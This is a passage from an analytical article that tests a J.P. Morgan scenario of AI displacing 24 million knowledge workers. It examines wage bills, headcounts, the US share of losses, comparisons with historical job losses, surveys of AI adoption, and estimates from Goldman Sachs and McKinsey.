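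These 370 million people would be only about a tenth of all workers. Lennon (2026), writing for UN News, reports an ILO projection of 186 million unemployed people this year, or 4.9% of the labour force, so about 3.6 billion people have work. If the 370 million earn $39 trillion, the rest share $19 trillion, or about $5,900 each.

Pay is very unequal across the world, but probably not that unequal. In 2019, the ILO estimated that the best-paid tenth of workers received about 49% of all labour income. That estimate adjusts for local prices, and the share would be higher at market exchange rates. But knowledge workers are not simply the best-paid tenth, since they include bookkeepers in Hanoi and exclude well-paid electricians in Toronto.

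The figures fit better if the $39 trillion refers to the early 2030s, like the AI spending. If labour income grows by 5% a year, it will reach about $82 trillion in 2031, and $39 trillion would be just under half of that. In the video, the strategists don't say which year the wages are for, but they say they compare AI revenue with what the world "currently" spends on information technology, which suggests that they may have used today's wages too.

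The size of the mismatch also depends on whether "wages" means salaries or the full cost of employing someone. The ILO's measure is closer to full cost. As Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains, it includes benefits in kind, employers' social contributions and what self-employed people earn from their work. If the bank's $39 trillion covers salaries alone, the comparable total and the mismatch are even larger.

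### American pay and everyone else's

According to J.P. Morgan Private Bank's earlier figures, 71 million of the knowledge workers are Americans who earn $85,000 each, or $6 trillion in all. That leaves $33 trillion for the 299 million knowledge workers in the rest of the world, or about $110,000 each. They would then earn 30% more than the Americans, which can't be right.

The table shows other ways to interpret the $39 trillion. One adds 39% to the American salary to reflect the full cost of employment, using the margin in the bank's April analysis. Another estimates pay in the early 2030s by assuming that American pay rises by 4% a year for six years.

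| Meaning of the $39 trillion | Per worker in the United States | Per worker elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries today | $85,000 | $110,000 |
| Full employment cost today | $118,000 | $102,000 |
| Salaries in the early 2030s | $108,000 | $105,000 |
| Full employment cost in the early 2030s | $150,000 | $95,000 |

Only the last row is at all believable, and even there the average knowledge worker abroad costs nearly two-thirds as much as an American. That could be true if almost all of the 299 million work in Western Europe, Japan and other rich places, but it is unlikely if many work in India or China.

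The bank may also have used a broader definition for its American count than for its global one. The 71 million workers it counts in the United States equal about 45% of American payroll jobs. The ILO classes 44.3% of workers in high-income countries as managers, professionals or technicians, so the American figure looks like a count of those groups. If the Outlook uses a narrower definition, fewer than 71 million Americans would qualify, and their average pay would be higher.

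If a worker costs $100,000 in full and earns a salary of $72,000, then 370 million workers earn about $27 trillion, and $3.5 trillion is 13% of that rather than the scenario's 9%. The strategists therefore seem to have used a similar amount per worker in both calculations, but it's still unclear whether they meant it as pay or as full cost.

### How many knowledge workers there are

The ILO found that managers, professionals and technicians made up 20.1% of the world's workers in 2023. That share of 3.6 billion workers is about 725 million people, almost twice the workforce implied by the bank's scenario.

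Professionals alone made up 10.4%, or about 375 million. This is very close to 370 million, though the match may be a coincidence. The ILO's category of professionals includes doctors, university teachers and software developers, but not managers, technicians or clerks, so it would be a strange choice for a study of office automation.

Counting clerks as knowledge workers makes a big difference in rich countries. *Employment by occupation and sex* (2026), from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, sorts Japanese workers into the ILO's categories. In 2024, Japan had 1.2 million managers, 13.2 million professionals and technicians, and 14.2 million clerical workers. Including the clerical workers raises knowledge workers' share of employment from 21% to 42%. Clerks would add a smaller share worldwide, since poorer countries have fewer offices.

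Software companies often put the number of knowledge workers at a billion or more. Reaching a billion from 725 million means counting another 275 million clerks, sales agents and call-centre staff. This broader definition is defensible, because most of these people spend their day handling information, but it adds a lot of low-paid work.

If the wage bill stays the same, the choice of definition changes the number of displaced jobs and leaves the percentage alone. A larger workforce that shares $39 trillion has lower average pay, so the same AI spending replaces proportionally more people. The headcount cancels out:

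**share of jobs displaced = spending that replaces labour ÷ (cost ratio × total wage bill)**

With the scenario's numbers, that is $1.2 trillion ÷ (0.5 × $39 trillion), or 6.2% over five years.

| Knowledge workers | Average pay | Jobs displaced over five years | Displacement rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million | $105,000 | 23 million | 1.2% |
| 725 million | $54,000 | 45 million | 1.2% |
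| 1 billion | $39,000 | 62 million | 1.2% |

The reported rate is 1.3%, but the bank's "about nine percent" is loose enough to cover the difference.

So the 1.3% is less sensitive than the 24 million to errors in the headcount, but it still depends on the wage bill. The best-paid tenth of workers would have earned about $28 trillion in 2024 on the ILO's 49% estimate, which would raise the rate to 1.7% a year.

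The larger job counts also require cheaper AI. To cost half as much as a worker who earns $39,000, AI has to do the job for $19,500, including the cost of checking its work. For many workers in poorer countries, it would have to be cheaper still. A total of a billion knowledge workers therefore doesn't by itself justify raising the estimate from 24 million displaced jobs to 62 million, because a cost ratio of one half is harder to reach with low-paid workers.

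### Two-thirds of the losses in one country

In its American figures, the bank assumes that two-thirds of the displaced jobs are in the United States. The country would then lose 16 million jobs in five years, or 3.2 million a year. The annual loss is about 2% of its roughly 159 million payroll jobs.

In the scenario, AI displaces 16 million jobs in the United States in five years, or 22.5% of the bank's count of 71 million American knowledge workers. The other 8 million displaced jobs would be 2.7% of the 299 million knowledge workers elsewhere. A knowledge job in the United States would be about eight times as likely to be displaced as one abroad.

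The American total depends heavily on this share. The United States has 71 million of the 370 million knowledge workers, and the first row below shows its job losses if they are in the same proportion.

| American share of displaced jobs | American jobs over five years | Share of US payrolls per year | Share of the 71 million over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 4.6 million | 0.6% | 6.5% |
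| One-third | 8 million | 1.0% | 11% |
| One-half | 12 million | 1.5% | 17% |
| Two-thirds | 16 million | 2.0% | 22.5% |

There are decent reasons to expect an American share above 19%. An AI system that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a $118,000 employee in Chicago, but not if it replaces a $20,000 employee in Manila. The ILO also finds that the share of jobs exposed to generative AI rises with a country's income. American companies may adopt AI sooner, since many of the leading suppliers are American and sell mainly in English.

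Most of these reasons apply to other rich countries too. German, Japanese and Australian employers also pay high salaries and can buy the same models. American employers can dismiss people more easily than most European employers can, but this matters less if companies mostly leave roles unfilled, as the bank expects. For the American share to reach two-thirds, American companies would have to stay well ahead of companies in every other rich country for most of the five years.

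An insurer in Munich can use a data centre in Wisconsin to settle claims, and the job displaced is then German, so the location of the data centres isn't a good argument either.

The strategists may have assumed that two-thirds of AI spending would be American and applied the same share to jobs. But the American share of jobs would be smaller than the share of spending, because replacing an American costs more. If an American worker costs $118,000 a year and the AI costs half that, displacing 16 million Americans would take about $945 billion a year, or 79% of the $1.2 trillion that replaces labour. The other 8 million workers would then cost their employers about $64,000 each.

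That split would make $100,000 a sensible average wage for displaced workers, since most of them would be Americans. But it wouldn't explain why the bank's wage bill also implies an average of about $105,000 for knowledge workers overall.

### Factory jobs and the Great Recession

According to webindia123, the strategists wrote that losing 2% of payrolls a year would be more than four times the pace of American manufacturing job losses in the 2000s. They said it would approach the rate of job losses in the Great Recession but last five years instead of two.

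US manufacturing employment fell from about 17.3 million in January 2000 to 11.5 million in January 2010. In the Great Recession, total payrolls fell from about 138.4 million in January 2008 to 129.7 million in February 2010. The payroll survey of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is the standard source for both declines.

| Episode | Jobs lost | Length | Jobs lost per year | Share of all US payrolls per year |
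|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing in the 2000s | 5.8 million | 10 years | 0.6 million | 0.44% |
| Great Recession | 8.7 million | 25 months | 4.2 million | 3.0% |
| Scenario, two-thirds in the US | 16 million | 5 years | 3.2 million | 2.0% |

The manufacturing comparison is accurate, since 2.0% is about four and a half times 0.44%. The word "approaching" overstates the recession comparison, because the scenario's yearly pace is only two-thirds of the recession's, although its total loss would be nearly twice as large.

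Dividing by all payrolls also makes the scenario look four times worse than the decline of manufacturing in the 2000s, because factories employed far fewer Americans than offices do. For workers in the affected occupations, it would be only somewhat worse. Factories lost a third of their jobs in ten years, or about 4% a year, while American knowledge workers would lose 22.5% of theirs in five years, or about 5% a year.

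A bigger problem is that the historical figures are net, while the scenario's figure is gross, with no new jobs subtracted. When one factory closed and another opened, the BLS total for manufacturing recorded only the difference. The total for all payrolls also includes every new job in hospitals, restaurants and schools. Between January 2000 and January 2008, American manufacturing lost about 3.5 million jobs while total payrolls grew by more than 7 million.

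Suppose the United States would add 1.5 million jobs a year without AI. If AI displaced 3.2 million jobs a year and created none, payroll employment would fall by 1.7 million a year, or about 1%, which is a third of the recession's pace. Any jobs AI created would make the decline smaller.

The scenario's displacement looks smaller when compared with gross job cuts. By the BLS's count, private American employers cut 7 to 8 million jobs in an ordinary quarter at workplaces that are shrinking or closing, and other workplaces add about as many. The scenario's 800,000 a quarter would increase those cuts by roughly a tenth. The comparison is inexact because the scenario also counts jobs that employers would have added but didn't.

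Still, a tenth more could do a lot of damage if the new jobs didn't come. The asset manager PIMCO's *The AI driven productivity tide may not lift all boats* estimates that nearly one million fewer American jobs would raise the unemployment rate by 0.5 percentage points if none of the workers left the labour force. At the same ratio, 16 million fewer jobs would raise it by more than 8 points. This worst case assumes that nobody finds other work for five years.

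How long the displacement lasts may matter as much as its yearly pace. Employers usually start hiring again when a recession ends and customers return. After an AI shock, output might recover without a recovery in office hiring. Chase has described a path on which mass unemployment first reduces consumption, wages and GDP, and productivity gains then make the economy larger than before. Even in that second phase, workers might not get their old kind of job back.

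J.P. Morgan Private Bank's examples of long transitions each took 40 years. By its figures, American farm employment fell from about 10 million in 1930 to 3.5 million in 1970, and manufacturing lost over 6.5 million jobs between 1979 and 2019. At 3.2 million jobs a year, the scenario would take about two years to displace as many.

If 16 million jobs were displaced over 20 years, the period Chase used in its earlier analysis of automation, the losses would equal 0.5% of payrolls a year, close to the pace of manufacturing job losses in the 2000s.

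### Why it matters where the losses fall

The strategists saw more danger in losses concentrated in particular occupations or regions than in the total. The history of American manufacturing supports this view. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the country into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose industries faced competition from fast-growing Chinese imports with those whose industries mostly didn't.

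In places that faced more competition from Chinese imports, unemployment rose and more people stopped looking for work. Wages fell outside the factories too, as people who had lost factory jobs competed for other local work and had less to spend in local shops. Government payments for disability, unemployment and healthcare went up. Few people moved away. The shock was severe for the towns it hit but modest for the country as a whole. The economists estimated that Chinese imports explained only about a quarter of the national decline in manufacturing jobs over the period they studied.

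The same economists and two colleagues followed these places to 2019 in *Places versus People* (2025). Total employment there recovered after 2010 and eventually exceeded its earlier level. But most of the new jobs went to young adults and immigrants, often in lower-paid services such as retail and hospitality. The former factory workers mostly stayed where they were and didn't fully recover their earnings. The net job figure for these places would have looked healthy by 2019, so new jobs alone are not a good reason to dismiss gross displacement.

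Office workers might do better than factory workers did, because college graduates move between cities more readily and many knowledge jobs are in large cities with plenty of other employers. Workers in a smaller city that depends on one insurer's claims centre have less protection. Moving also doesn't help people whose occupation is shrinking everywhere, since they would compete with applicants who have the same experience in the next city.

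AI could affect some occupations more than others, and employers looking for jobs to automate would probably start with the highly exposed ones. The ILO rates the jobs of about 95 million managers, professionals and technicians worldwide, or 13.1% of those in such occupations, as highly exposed to generative AI. They include accountants and software developers. If all 24 million displaced jobs came from this group, it would lose a quarter of its jobs in five years, or about 5% a year instead of 1.3%. Adding highly exposed clerks, call-centre sales staff and similar workers brings the group to about 270 million and lowers the rate to 1.8% a year.

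In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect office and administrative support to be among the main areas of US job decline over the next decade, along with retail, sales, transport and logistics. More than 70% of the declining employment they identify is in the lower-paid 40% of the workforce. That fits badly with the scenario's assumption that each displaced worker costs $100,000. If each cost $60,000 and AI still cost half as much as the worker, the same spending on AI would displace 40 million people rather than 24 million.

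Changing occupation can also be harder than changing employer. For example, an administrator would need longer to become a nurse than to find another administrative job. Ramírez and colleagues find that only about one in seven of the workers who need to change occupation could do so with little or no retraining, and that roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification.

Because the losses are concentrated among knowledge workers, employers could also absorb fewer of them by leaving vacancies unfilled. The scenario's annual losses equal 2% of all American payroll jobs, but about 4.5% of the jobs held by the 71 million knowledge workers. If 10% of those workers leave their jobs each year, as at JPMorgan, employers would have to leave nearly half of the vacancies unfilled to make the cuts without layoffs. If the losses fell on only half of the knowledge workforce, employers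 could fill almost none of the vacancies in that half for five years.

People already in those jobs might hardly notice, while new graduates would find few openings. There are early signs of this. Young people's employment fell in the Stanford payroll study, and J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Is AI really driving an increase in layoffs* reports that employment of mid-level and senior workers in the same fields rose. A 25-year-old and a 50-year-old in the same accountancy practice could therefore face very different risks, though both count equally in the 370 million.

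## How far AI is used at work today

JP Morgan's strategists think companies are still at an early stage of adopting AI. According to webindia123, they wrote that AI assists only 6% of work hours in the United States, although two-thirds of tasks may in theory be exposed to it. The 6% figure estimates actual use in a particular week.

### Where the 6% comes from

ANI's account gives no source for the 6%, but the figure matches one from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images, assisted 6.3% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024.

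*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) measures the work hours assisted by generative AI as a share of the hours worked by all employed adults, including those who never use it. Qualtrics collects about 5,000 survey responses each quarter, and the economists who designed the survey weight them to match the official household survey. People who used generative AI for their job in the previous week report on how many workdays they used it. In the second quarter, 39.2% of employed adults had used it for work in the past week. If these users work average hours, AI assists about 16% of their work time, or a little over six hours of a 40-hour week.

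These estimates are rough and rely on people's memory of how they spent a week. J.P. Morgan Asset Management, citing the same economists' 2025 work, gives a range of 2% to 8% of hours.

Workers may also use AI very little during an assisted hour. The survey therefore includes a question about how many more hours users would have needed to do the same work without it. These extra hours add up to 2.2% of all work hours, which means AI saves about 21 minutes per assisted hour.

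A saving of 2.2% of hours across the country's 159 million payroll jobs equals the work of about 3.5 million people. That is slightly more than the 3.2 million American jobs a year that AI would displace in the scenario, yet employment studies have found no job losses close to that size. People may be overestimating the time they save, but more likely they mostly spend it on other work.

### Where the two-thirds comes from

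The two-thirds figure probably comes from Goldman Sachs. J.P. Morgan Asset Management cites a Goldman finding that two-thirds of US occupations are exposed to AI, but only 6% to 7% of workers are at risk of full displacement. Goldman's economists first published the figure in March 2023. They used databases that describe the work in each occupation and judged which activities AI could do, without surveying workers.

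If the figure comes from Goldman, somebody has presented a share of occupations as a share of tasks. The two can differ widely. If three occupations have ten tasks each, and AI could do five tasks in the first, one in the second and none in the third, then two-thirds of the occupations are exposed but only a fifth of the tasks. Goldman itself estimated in 2023 that AI could take over about a quarter of work.

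In other exposure studies, the share of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on the threshold. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, discusses a 2023 paper which found that AI language models could affect at least 10% of tasks for around 80% of American workers, but at least half of tasks for only 19%. In that paper, a task is exposed if access to a model would at least halve the time a person needs for it. The person still does the task, so this kind of exposure doesn't measure replacement.

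### Why the gap is not 60 points

The 6% is a share of hours, while the two-thirds is a share of tasks (or occupations). Some tasks take much longer than others, so the 60-point gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much further AI use has to go.

Suppose an accountant spends eight hours a week drafting letters and reconciling accounts, and the other 32 with clients. Two of her three tasks are exposed, but they take up only 20% of her time. If AI halves the time they take, she finishes them in four hours and works a 36-hour week. AI then assists 11% of her hours, and that share can't rise to two-thirds because she already uses AI for every exposed task.

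Exposure is also a mediocre predictor of who uses AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. The researchers ran the survey four times between August 2025 and May 2026. Exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption across occupations, depending on the exposure score used.

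Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their exposure would suggest. Bick and colleagues think this may be because many have modest technical skills or face rules on compliance and data privacy. Workers with a lot of autonomy use it more than expected. This complicates the scenario, because clerical jobs look the easiest to automate, while autonomous professionals are well placed to keep the time they save.

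The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI. But even among people who do the same task, many don't use AI for it. The share who do is never above 70%, and it reaches 50% in fewer than 3% of tasks.

### Counting firms, workers and hours

Recent American surveys give very different answers, mainly because they count different things.

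| What the survey counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whose firm has adopted AI, according to senior leaders | 78% | November 2025 |
| Workers who say they use generative AI for their job | 41% | November 2025 |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Firms that use AI in a business function, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
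| Firms that use AI in a business function | just over 21% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Work hours that AI assists | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Work hours that AI saves | 2.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |

The 78% comes from an Atlanta Fed survey reported by TechInformed, and the 41% comes from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Somebody who uses AI once a month would say yes to the question behind the 41% and probably no to the one behind the 39.2%, so the difference between those two figures doesn't indicate a decline.

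A firm can count as an AI adopter while using AI for almost none of its work. For example, at an insurer whose 200 employees work a total of 8,000 hours a week, two people in marketing each use AI for an hour a day to write advertisements. That is ten hours a week, or about 0.1% of the total. The official business survey counts this insurer as an adopter, just like a competitor whose AI settles every routine claim. If the survey weights firms by employment, all 200 employees count as working for an adopter, including the 198 who never use AI.

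Surveys of firms can also understate AI use. If 50 claims analysts use a chatbot on their own phones, the manager who fills in the survey may not know and may answer no. This helps explain why a larger share of workers than of firms report using AI.

The main official source is the U.S. Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that the share using AI was 32% when they weighted firms by employment. By August, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using AI, according to Poleg's *Data Dashboard*.

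Older figures from the same survey are not comparable because the question changed. According to a Federal Reserve staff note (2026), the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, and has since asked about AI in "any of its business functions". The insurer with the AI advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one without changing how it used AI.

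Firms have become good at predicting their own adoption. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by then, according to TechInformed. Two years earlier, they had expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Since the end of 2025, the share has risen by about three percentage points in half a year. At that pace, roughly half of American firms would use AI by the middle of 2031, though many would use it no more intensively than the insurer does.

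AI companies' records are more detailed but don't cover people who don't use AI. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with studies of conversations on Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and found little agreement among the four sources on which tasks people use AI for. One reason is that researchers can rarely tell a user's occupation from a conversation. For example, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were put in a category for editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list that work as a task.

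Several studies of AI's effect on jobs use such records to decide which occupations are most affected. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) used Claude records, as did the Anthropic economists who found no rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Bick and colleagues think such records are probably an inaccurate proxy.

The volume of AI use is also a poor measure of how many people use it. AI agents carry out a task over many steps and use far more tokens than an ordinary chat, so a few thousand programmers switching to agents can raise total usage more than millions of new chatbot users.

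### Why adoption may stay gradual

Many companies try AI and then fail to extend it. De Lima, Johnston and Malin (2026), writing for S&P Global, report that only 37% of recent AI initiatives are live and delivering value. Even a successful project takes 18 to 36 months to get from a pilot to full scale, according to a McKinsey estimate cited by the Miami Herald. At that pace, a company that starts a pilot in January 2027 would finish between mid-2028 and the start of 2030. A company that has to start again after a failed first attempt could easily miss the scenario's deadline.

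Part of the delay comes from integrating AI with a company's existing systems. An insurer can give its analysts a chatbot in a day, but an AI system that settles claims needs access to policy records, payment systems and the rules for exceptions. In J.P. Morgan Private Bank's webcast, Sitara Sundar said that businesses outside the technology sector were still in the early stages of integrating AI.

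Workers also have to learn how to use AI. Bick and colleagues found that people who use AI for one task are more likely to use it for others, and that experienced users apply it to more of their work. They suggest that learning the tools takes effort at first, but each further use is easy. If so, adoption would be slow at first, but use would deepen even if the models did not improve.

Liability is harder to overcome with practice. The researchers note that some work that makes little use of AI involves care or safety, where someone has to answer for mistakes. The bank's April analysis made a similar argument about lawyers and accountants.

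J.P. Morgan Wealth Management acknowledges that public opposition could also slow adoption. Unlike the other obstacles, this opposition would probably grow as AI displaced more people. After the first few million job losses, employers might find it harder to cut the next few million, especially if the losses were concentrated in one region or occupation.

### The case that agents will speed it up

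An agent that works alone avoids some of these delays. Workers adopt a chatbot one at a time, and each has to learn when to use it. If an agent can settle routine claims from start to finish, one manager can decide to use it for the whole department.

There is evidence that people increasingly give AI entire tasks. J.P. Morgan Asset Management describes users who let a model work on a task for minutes or even hours. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps, account for more than half of AI usage, up from almost none at the start of 2025. Because this share is measured by volume, it shows that heavy users have changed their habits but is weaker evidence about everyone else.

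New firms could also speed up the spread of AI because they have no old systems to connect it to. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *How AI adoption by small businesses could reshape the economy* (2026) finds that adoption by small businesses is accelerating, especially among newer ones. If these newer businesses take customers from older competitors, AI use can spread even if no established company completes its pilot.

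Experts disagree about how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably. A Carnegie Endowment paper on the jobs debate lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who expect this within five to ten years, helped by agents, investment and the automation of AI research. It uses the label "the patient" for those who expect slower change, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

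The surveys don't yet show a surge, but the 6% figure could easily miss one because it counts only hours that people work. When an agent takes over from an analyst who has retired, 40 hours a week of human work disappear, and none of them are counted as assisted hours. AI could displace millions of people while the share of assisted hours stayed flat, so a low share is weaker evidence against the scenario than it looks.

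### Slow adoption and high spending

The strategists say that gradual, uneven adoption could limit widespread displacement, and that businesses outside the technology sector must move beyond pilots for AI investments to deliver the expected returns. Both statements are reasonable, but the slow adoption that would protect jobs would also make those returns harder to achieve.

If slow adoption halved business spending on AI, the jobs figure would fall to 12 million, but spending by all customers would be about $500 billion a year short of break-even. An investor who expects slow adoption to limit job losses would need to assume the same slow adoption when valuing the data centres.

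A delay would hurt the data centres more than it would help workers. If businesses reached $2.4 trillion three years late, the 24 million jobs would still be displaced, only later. The bank assumes that AI chips have five years to earn back their cost, so a chip installed at the end of 2029 would have used up more than half of that time before businesses reached $2.4 trillion.

The two statements are consistent if "gradual" describes only the next few years. In an earlier article, Chase expected the productivity gains from AI to arrive gradually and peak toward the end of the decade. Spending could then be low in 2027 and still reach the required level in the early 2030s, so today's adoption figures are weak evidence of whether the scenario will come true.

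They are also consistent if companies spend heavily on AI and keep their staff. De Lima and colleagues found that 64% of companies using AI aim to make processes more efficient, 59% to make employees more productive and only 24% to reduce headcount. AI could then bring in the revenue with a lower replacement share and fewer than 24 million displaced jobs, though companies may cut staff without having planned to.

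### What the scenario needs by the early 2030s

Wide adoption alone would not account for the AI spending in JP Morgan's scenario. If all 346 million knowledge workers who keep their jobs had a $30-a-month AI subscription, employers would pay about $125 billion a year. In the scenario, employers spend $1.2 trillion on AI for these workers, nearly ten times as much, so most of the workers would have to use AI far more heavily than a typical chatbot user does.

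How heavily employees would have to use AI depends on how many employers adopt it. In the table, some firms adopt AI in earnest and the rest spend nothing on it. The adoption shares of 32% and 78% are American examples, although the scenario is global. The last column shows how much of the remaining employees' time AI would have to assist to pay for itself, if an employee costs $100,000 a year and each assisted hour still saves 21 minutes.

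| Share of knowledge workers at adopting firms | Jobs displaced at those firms over five years | Yearly AI spending per remaining employee | Hours that AI must assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 20% | $12,700 | 36% |
| 50% | 13% | $7,500 | 21% |
| 78% | 8% | $4,500 | 13% |
| 100% | 6.5% | $3,500 | 10% |

If few companies adopt AI, each would have to cut a fifth of its knowledge workers in five years to reach 24 million displaced jobs, which would be hard to do just by leaving vacancies unfilled. If every company adopts it, each could cut a much smaller share, but all of them, including small ones in poorer countries, would have to get past the pilot stage within about five years.

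The assisted hours look achievable. The American share will reach 14% by mid-2031 if it keeps rising by about 1.5 percentage points a year, or 26% if it keeps growing by a third each year. The share should be higher among knowledge workers than among all workers. In science occupations it was already 10.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick and colleagues. Figures for single occupations are noisy, however, and the science share had been 12.7% the quarter before and 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025.

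The scenario's spending assumption is harder to meet. If businesses spend $200 billion on AI in 2026, the scenario requires them to spend 12 times as much by 2031, while assisted hours would grow only about fourfold even at the faster rate. Spending per assisted hour would therefore have to roughly triple while the price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. Better models and heavier use might account for some of the increase. The rest would have to come from agents that work without a person, and companies would need to trust them with whole jobs on a scale that no adoption survey has yet recorded.

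## How other banks' and consultancies' estimates compare

Published estimates of AI's effect on jobs range from 200,000 jobs at the world's banks to 300 million jobs worldwide. JP Morgan's 24 million falls between them, but the estimates are hard to compare because the researchers counted different things. Some counted jobs that AI could affect, while others modelled how many workers it would displace or asked employers about their plans. JP Morgan's strategists used a less common method, starting from what businesses might spend.

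### Counting exposed jobs

Researchers count exposed jobs by breaking each occupation into tasks, judging which ones AI could do and adding up the results. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) gives the best-known total, 300 million jobs worldwide, and estimates that AI could automate tasks that take up 25% of American work hours.

When Goldman's economists first published the 300 million figure in 2023, they described it as the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs, which is not the same as 300 million people. If AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four bookkeepers, that would count as one exposed job, although all four would still have most of their work to do. Goldman was still using the figure three years later, when AI models had become far more capable, so it has probably not recalculated it.

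McKinsey's equivalent estimate for the United States is much higher. *Agents, robots, and us* estimates that already demonstrated technology could in theory automate activities that fill about 57% of work hours. This figure includes robots as well as software, which explains at least part of the difference from Goldman's 25%. McKinsey describes it as a measure of technical potential, not a forecast of job losses.

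A third example suggests how ambitious JP Morgan's scenario is. The AI Journal's *12 Million Jobs Lost to AI by 2030* (2026) cites an MIT study in which AI could handle 11.7% of American jobs, worth $1.2 trillion in wages. If two-thirds of the scenario's displaced jobs were American and each cost employers $100,000 a year, those 16 million jobs would total $1.6 trillion a year, including about $1.15 trillion in wages. Companies would have to automate nearly everything the MIT researchers thought AI could do within five years. AI can presumably do more now, since models have improved since the study.

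Exposure counts help identify which occupations to watch, but they don't account for when AI will be adopted, what it will cost or whether employers will choose to use it. Neil Thompson of MIT, interviewed in Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*, says that once a model can do a task, the company still has to give it the right information, which may include private records, and the finished system has to be worth its cost. Thompson's laboratory has found that in many cases the system isn't worth the cost.

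Thompson also argues that partial automation can raise or lower employment, depending on which tasks AI takes over. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the streets. Many more people could then drive for a living, so the number of drivers rose and their pay fell. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders with higher pay. An exposure count would not distinguish between these effects on employment and pay.

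### How Goldman gets to 9%

Goldman counts far more workers as exposed to AI than it expects AI to displace. Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers, or 15 million people, over ten years.

Briggs starts from a forecast that AI will raise productivity by 15% once companies have fully adopted it. He then applies the historical relationship between productivity gains from technology and the number of workers displaced. His 9% implies that each 1% gain displaces about 0.6% of workers. If companies kept producing the same amount, they would need 13% fewer workers (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15).

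A year earlier, Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong had used the same forecast of 15% but reached a lower estimate. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), they put displacement at 6% to 7%, with a range of 3% to 14% under other assumptions. They had examined more than 800 occupations, considering factors such as how repetitive the tasks were and how much damage an AI error could do. They estimated that 2.5% of employment would be at risk if companies only extended the uses AI already had and cut jobs in proportion to the time saved.

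Goldman Sachs raised its estimate to over 9% in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Its productivity forecast hadn't changed, so the roughly 40% increase must come from a different assumption about how many workers productivity gains displace. The method seems to have changed too, from judging occupations one by one to applying a historical average. That makes the old range of 3% to 14% a better guide to Goldman's uncertainty than the new single figure.

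Briggs's latest note, from October, puts displacement at up to 9% of workers and the further loss of employment from slower hiring at 3%, Lichtenberg reports. JP Morgan counts unfilled vacancies as displaced jobs, so its figure may be most comparable to the sum of the two Goldman figures, up to 12%.

Goldman expects unemployment to rise by much less than the number of jobs displaced, because most displaced workers find other work. In the bank's historical data, each percentage point of productivity growth from technology raises the unemployment rate by 0.3 points, and the effect disappears after two years. A 15% gain over ten years is 1.5 points a year, which would raise the unemployment rate by a little under half a point. If the same gain came over five years, the length of JP Morgan's scenario, it would be 3 points a year and would raise the rate by almost a full point.

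These averages assume a steady pace, which Briggs doubts. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew but fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. He also found that in 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, employment fell over five years by an extra 4% for each percentage point rise in the national unemployment rate. In a recession that raised unemployment by three points, an occupation of 100,000 people would therefore lose about 12,000 more jobs than if unemployment had not risen.

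### McKinsey's 11 million

Ramírez and colleagues at McKinsey estimate that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs over the next decade. The number could range from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how quickly companies adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour.

Estrada (2026) reports in Fortune that McKinsey's study assumes machines could absorb half of American work hours by 2035. Yet 11 million people are only about 7% of the workforce. These figures are consistent only if most people whose tasks disappear take on other tasks in the same occupation. The researchers do expect this, and estimate that more than 70% of workers will have to spend over 15% of their time on new tasks. JP Morgan's strategists also think disruption within jobs is more likely than the loss of whole jobs.

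McKinsey's 11 million is hard to compare with JP Morgan's figure because it covers only workers in occupations that shrink. If AI displaced 20,000 accountants while new business created 25,000 other accounting jobs, the occupation would grow. McKinsey's total would then apparently exclude the 20,000 displaced accountants, while JP Morgan would count them all. McKinsey also includes jobs lost to warehouse machines and to broader economic changes, which don't belong in an estimate of knowledge work displaced by AI.

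### What employers expect

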